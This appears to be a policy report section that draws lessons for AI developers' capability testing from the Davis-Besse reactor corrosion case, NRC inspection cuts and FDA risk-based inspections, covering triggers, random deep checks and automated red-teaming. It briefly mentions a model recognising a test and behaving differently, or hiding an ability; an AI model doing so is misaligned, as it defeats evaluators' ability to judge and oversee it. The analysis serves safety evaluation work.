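In March 2002, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from a cracked tube and corroded more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which was not designed to withstand the pressure, still held the water in. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. Davis-Besse had received only green ratings under the new process. The corrosion probably began around 1996, so the NRC's previous inspection programme had missed it too.

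There were warning signs, but none crossed a limit. Until mid-1998, unexplained leakage of cooling water was about 0.06 gallons a minute or less. After the owner, FirstEnergy, repaired a faulty valve in 1999, leakage stayed between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute. The NRC's limit was one gallon a minute, so its staff didn't pursue the difference. FirstEnergy later estimated that the leak that caused the hole was only about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit. A trigger based on change from the plant's normal leakage would have worked better than the fixed limit.

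Inspectors also came close to the fault without recognising it. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes how the senior inspector at the plant learned of acid deposits on the lid in 2000 but neither investigated them nor told his supervisor. Another NRC inspector watched tests of a weld on the lid the same week the company filmed the deposits. More hours of the same inspections might not have helped, because the inspectors didn't know what the deposits could mean. The NRC had a procedure for checking how plants controlled this kind of corrosion, but inspectors rarely used it, and the agency dropped it in 2000.

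Davis-Besse's good reputation made matters worse because, according to GAO, the NRC asked fewer questions about plants it considered good performers. Regional managers were busy with troubled plants, and the post of senior project engineer for Davis-Besse was vacant for much of the period. If the same specialists do the routine tests and the urgent assessments, an emergency in one domain can leave the others without their minimum testing. An AI developer would need to reserve some staff time for minimum testing and not allow urgent work to use it.

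A problem at another plant eventually led to the discovery of the hole. In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found serious cracks in tubes like those at Davis-Besse. The NRC then asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March, and the two sides settled on mid-February. NRC officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak to order an earlier shutdown, but they couldn't get that proof without shutting the reactor down. An AI trigger could fail in the same way if it required proof of a dangerous ability before allowing the deep assessment that might provide it.

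### Cutting the baseline

In July 2025 the NRC told inspectors to complete the minimum number of checks in each area. Before that, inspectors normally aimed for an average number within a permitted range. King later proposed larger cuts. The table shows these proposals, the 2025 changes and separate proposals for security.

| Area | Existing hours a year | Proposed hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
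| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem-solving, performance indicators and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The Commission approved the plan with changes on 25 March 2026 (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). A 175-hour engineering inspection will take place every three years, rather than every year as the staff had proposed. The staff also wanted to abolish a team inspection that examines how well a plant finds and corrects its own problems. The Commission kept a smaller version, which Obadina and Siwy, in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, put at 35 hours a year. With both changes, the total would be about 1,163 hours, 42% below the existing level. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* gives the cut as 38%,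 the figure in the staff's plan.

The staff had good evidence that plants had become safer. Events that could have led to an accident fell by about 60% between 2000 and 2024, and emergency reactor shutdowns roughly halved. But plants improved under the larger baseline, so this doesn't show that they will be as safe with less inspection. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* adds that the baseline peaked at nearly 2,400 hours between 2007 and 2012, which makes the new level a bigger change than a comparison with 2000 suggests.

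The staff also looked for inspections that rarely found anything. In ten years, the team inspection they wanted to abolish had produced none of the 12 more serious findings made under its procedure. Crowell replied that the staff had misunderstood the inspection's purpose, which is to check that a company's own system for catching problems works. A low number of findings can mean that a plant is safe or, as at Davis-Besse, that inspectors aren't looking closely enough.

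The plan keeps every area on the list but inspects them in less depth, with fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, which caused the hole in Davis-Besse's reactor lid. The NRC made plants examine their reactor lids more thoroughly after 2002, which makes this reduction less risky. The staff acknowledged that inspectors might miss some hidden faults and take longer to notice early signs of declining safety. Former NRC commissioner Stephen Burns told KEYT, a regional news outlet, that reductions weren't wrong in themselves but required care and later evaluation.

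The NRC plans a review by December 2028 and can restore inspections if safety declines significantly. Crowell wanted the staff to specify in advance what would show that the cuts had done harm. An AI developer that reduces its minimum coverage should do the same, or it will be tempted to treat the absence of bad news as proof that the reduction was safe.

### Drug plants without a fixed interval

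US drug regulation moved further from a fixed minimum. Until 2012, the law required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to inspect every domestic drug plant at least once every two years. That year, the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act replaced this interval with a risk-based schedule. The FDA now considers a plant's past compliance, its recalls, the dangers of its products, and whether the agency has inspected it in the previous four years. A long gap between inspections can raise a plant's priority, but it doesn't guarantee an inspection.

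In 2016, GAO auditors found that the FDA might never have inspected almost 1,000 of about 3,000 foreign plants making drugs for the US market. The new risk-based schedule didn't cause this backlog, since the old two-year rule had never covered foreign plants and the share without any recorded inspection had been nearly twice as high in 2010. Ranking plants by risk may have helped, because it let the FDA move inspectors from well-known American plants to unknown foreign ones. But a plant that nobody has visited has no inspection record to use in the ranking. An AI developer has the same problem with an untested domain, and should treat the missing result as a reason to test it.

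### How AI models differ from reactors and drug plants

An AI rating should expire much sooner than a reactor's. A reactor changes slowly, so last year's inspection is still a useful guide to its condition. But an AI developer may replace its best model within months, and even an unchanged model can become more dangerous when users give it better tools.

The NRC also has decades of records on shutdowns, equipment failures and near accidents, and engineers can estimate how likely a fault is to damage a reactor's core. AI developers have no comparable record in most domains, so an absence of incidents gives them much weaker grounds for cutting minimum coverage. The FDA can judge a drug plant partly from the record of many others that make similar products, while only a few companies build frontier models.

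In other respects AI models are easier to inspect. A developer can copy a model, run thousands of tests at once, and repeat them later if it keeps the model. FirstEnergy had to shut down its reactor to examine the tubes properly. AI developers can therefore run a minimum set of automated tests much more often than nuclear operators can inspect a reactor. However, a model may itself recognise a test and behave differently, which a reactor can't do, although its operator might.

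### How deep and how often

A light test is deep enough if a model that fails it probably lacks the dangerous ability. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the frontier, suggests that evaluators choose tasks a model would have to manage before it could do the dangerous thing, then make a serious effort to get the model to complete them. For example, if a model can't find a simple flaw in a small program even with good tools and prompts, it is unlikely to break into a hardened network.

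Developers can also check the test itself. Before relying on a light cyber test, for instance, a company could run it on a model that experts have already found to be dangerous. If the test doesn't flag that model, it isn't deep enough. In a domain where no model has crossed a threshold, the company could give a model detailed notes from a specialist and see whether the test detects the improvement. This substitute is imperfect, but without some such check, a developer can't tell whether a model passed because it is safe or because the test missed the danger.

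The earlier inspection formula gives a starting point for the interval between tests. A developer could add the minimum to its existing work. Google's check for general changes in ability, for example, follows a round of post-training, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. Adding one light test per domain then would take little extra work. The developer would still need to test at fixed intervals between updates, in case users find better tools or prompts.

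### What should trigger a deep assessment?

METR's template combines light minimum testing with several triggers for more. Its example sets a maximum score for each listed danger on a benchmark that is cheap to run, well below the scores of human experts and the leading models of 2024. A model needs more intensive evaluation if it reaches any of these scores, reaches a limit on general ability, or has special training on biological data. After that, the company repeats the intensive evaluation whenever effective compute grows fourfold, and at least every six months.

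The following table gives examples of triggers that a frontier developer could set. The numbers are illustrative.

| Event | Possible rule | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A score near the alert level | The alert level falls within the score's margin of error | An ability that the test consistently understates |
| An unusual jump | The gain is more than twice the average of the last four models | A steady rise towards the threshold |
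| New tools or access | A model gets live internet access, or the developer plans to publish its weights | New tools that users build for themselves |
| An incident | A similar model causes serious harm or a near miss at any company | A danger that nobody has noticed |
| Time | Two years have passed since the last deep assessment | A crossing soon after that assessment |

The EU Code and company frameworks already include versions of most of these, but often leave the numbers to the developer or omit them. An incident at another company deserves more weight than it usually gets. The cracks at Oconee led to the discovery at Davis-Besse, after years of inspections at Davis-Besse itself had missed the problem.

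A trigger also has to allow for error in the test. Suppose a developer wants a deep assessment whenever the gap is 0.2 or less, and its light test has a standard error of 0.1. If it acts only when the measured gap is 0.2 or less, it will miss a model with a true gap of exactly 0.2 half the time. Raising the cut-off to about 0.36 would catch that model 95% of the time, but a model with a true gap of 0.4 would then cause a false alarm 36% of the time, up from 2%. If the developer ran enough extra light tests to halve the standard error, it could use a cut-off of about 0.28 and still catch the model at 0.2 95% of the time, with only a 1% chance of a false alarm for the model at 0.4. Extra light tests are usually much cheaper than an unnecessary deep assessment, though they reduce only random error.

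The developer also has to decide how much testing one alarm should trigger. Under METR's template, a high score in one domain leads to deeper evaluation in every domain where the company lacks a strong reason to think the model is safe. Suppose a light test in each of four domains has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and a deep assessment takes 20 team-days. If the errors are independent, a safe model has about a 19% chance of setting off at least one alarm. False alarms will take an average of 15 team-days per release if any alarm leads to assessments in all four domains, but only four if each alarm leads to an assessment in its own domain alone.

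A jump in general ability is a good reason to assess every domain, because it puts all the old estimates in doubt. A surprising score in a single domain is weaker evidence about the others, so the developer could respond with a deep assessment of that domain and a more thorough round of light tests in the rest.

Several small signs together should also be able to trigger a deep assessment. At Davis-Besse, each sign had a plausible explanation, and NRC found that nobody had put them together. An AI developer could appoint one person per domain to record odd test results, user reports and staff concerns, and to order a deep assessment when they accumulate. This takes judgement, so different people may apply it inconsistently, but it can take account of evidence that a numerical trigger can't, such as a tester's remark that a model feels slightly off.

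### Adding and removing domains

A low score is a poor reason to remove a domain from the list, since most domains far from a threshold will have low scores. Two better reasons are that experts no longer see a credible route from the ability to severe harm, or that another test already covers the same ability. The NRC's staff relied on the second reason when they proposed ending separate flood-protection inspections and moving the important checks into inspections of equipment and bad-weather precautions. A developer could similarly merge two domains after testing both on many models and finding that scores in one reliably predict scores in the other.

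When a developer removes a domain, it should publish its reasons and a date for reconsidering them, and keep running at least an occasional light test. Without that test, its staff will have no evidence of whether the decision is still right, as happened with persuasion after OpenAI removed it from its framework. The developer should also maintain the old test so that it can resume full testing quickly.

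The bar for adding a domain to the list can be lower. After an incident, an outside experiment or a discovery by an automated auditor, a developer could add a new danger provisionally for a year and run a rough, light test while researchers work on a better one. At the end of the year, the developer would have to keep the domain or explain why not. Without this deadline, the list would keep growing, and even a small minimum of testing in every domain would eventually take up most of the budget.

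### Random deep checks

If a developer runs deep assessments only when its light tests raise an alarm, it will find the false alarms but not the dangers the tests missed, so it can't learn how often the tests are wrong. One remedy is to also run deep assessments on a few domains picked at random from those it considers far from their thresholds.

Suppose that 10% of these judgements are wrong. Each random check then has a 90% chance of landing on a correct judgement, so the chance that n independent checks all miss the errors is 0.9^n. The chance of finding at least one error is 79% with 15 checks and 81% with 16, so a developer needs 16 checks to have at least an 80% chance. The next table shows how many checks are needed at other error rates, and how long they take a developer with five releases a year and one random check per release.

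| Share of judgements that are wrong | Checks needed for an 80% chance of finding an error | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 1.6 years |
| 10% | 16 | 3.2 years |
| 5% | 32 | 6.4 years |
| 1% | 161 | 32 years |

These figures assume that a deep assessment always reveals an error if there is one. If it missed a quarter of errors, the developer would need 21 checks at a 10% error rate. Even 16 checks, at 20 team-days each, would take 320 team-days, and by the end the developer would be using different models and probably different tests. A company that could run only one random check a year would need 16 years.

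Developers would therefore have to pool their results. At a 10% error rate, ten companies that each ran two checks a year would have an 88% chance of finding at least one error in that year. They would need to agree on what counts as "far" and as an error. They would also need to use different light tests, or at least record which ones they used. If all ten relied on the same faulty biology benchmark, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and their 20 checks would provide less evidence than 20 independent ones.

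Finding no errors would be only modestly reassuring. After 16 checks without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. It would take 59 such checks to show that the rate was below 5%.

Random checks use scarce expert time and mostly find nothing, so developers may well resent them, and a very small company probably shouldn't run them. For large developers, they have two advantages that more testing near the thresholds can't provide. They can reveal that a light test consistently understates what models can do, if the experts use different methods. They also make it riskier to report an optimistic gap, if someone outside the company chooses the domain. That person could pick the most dangerous domains more often, but every domain should have some chance of being picked.

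### Who should run the tests?

Developers are best placed to run the frequent light tests. They have access to models during training, can test each new version within hours, and don't have to send anyone else a version with reduced safeguards. But they also have a strong interest in low scores. Nuclear plant operators have a similar conflict of interest when they report their own performance indicators to the NRC, which is why inspectors check some of the data.

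Davis-Besse shows how an internal check can fail even without deliberate deception. In 2000, FirstEnergy's quality auditors praised the thorough cleaning of acid from the reactor lid, although much of it was still there. The NRC learned that the auditors had relied on paperwork and hadn't looked at the lid, watched the cleaning or seen the videotapes. An outside tester who only reads a developer's report could make the same mistake. The tester would do better to rerun a random sample of the light tests on the model itself, using some questions the developer has never seen.

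Government institutes that already test many companies' models are well placed to do this. They could also choose the domains for random deep checks, pool the results, and warn every developer when a light test proves unreliable. Private testers could do the same work, but they depend on developers for access, as do government institutes without legal powers.

Deep assessments would probably work best with a mix of permanent and visiting experts. People who work inside a company for months learn how it really uses its models, much as the NRC's resident inspectors get to know their plants, but they may also come to accept its habits and explanations. Crowell wanted the NRC to keep its team inspection partly because it brings in inspectors who don't work at the plant. He also thought the nuclear industry's own assessments could usefully supplement independent inspection but not replace it.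 AI has too few specialists for outside experts to repeat all of a developer's work, so they should concentrate on triggered assessments and random checks.

### Adaptive testing on a fixed budget

Software can also apply a minimum and a trigger within a single round of automated testing. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Microsoft Research in which one AI model writes tests, the model being tested responds, and a third model judges the response. The system first tries every risk category. It then runs more of its remaining tests on categories where it has found failures, while still returning to those where the results are uncertain.

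The system uses Thompson sampling to choose which category to test. In its usual form, this method keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each category, draws one value at random from each range, and tests the category with the highest draw. A category with few tests has a wide range, so it sometimes gets tested even if it has produced no failures. As results come in, the ranges narrow and testing concentrates on the weakest categories. The system also varies the setting and form of its questions so that it doesn't keep finding the same failure.

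Zhang and colleagues' system found more failures than a fixed set of prompts did in every model where the two could be compared. This also held for agents that could use simulated tools. As with OpenAI's auditor agents, these results don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. The system's findings also depended on which models wrote and judged the tests, which is a good reason to have people review the most important results.

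The method favours categories with the most failures and isn't designed to estimate how close a model is to a threshold, so it may keep testing a weakness after the developer knows enough to act. A developer could fix this by handing a category to experts once it sets off a trigger and using the remaining runs elsewhere. The method could also abandon a category too early if the model hides an ability there.

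Results from adaptive tests are also harder to compare over time, because each model gets different questions. A developer with 1,000 runs and four domains could reserve 100 runs per domain for a fixed test, repeated on every model, and let the software allocate the other 600 to search for failures that the fixed questions miss. The fixed test would provide minimum coverage of each domain and show the trend across models.
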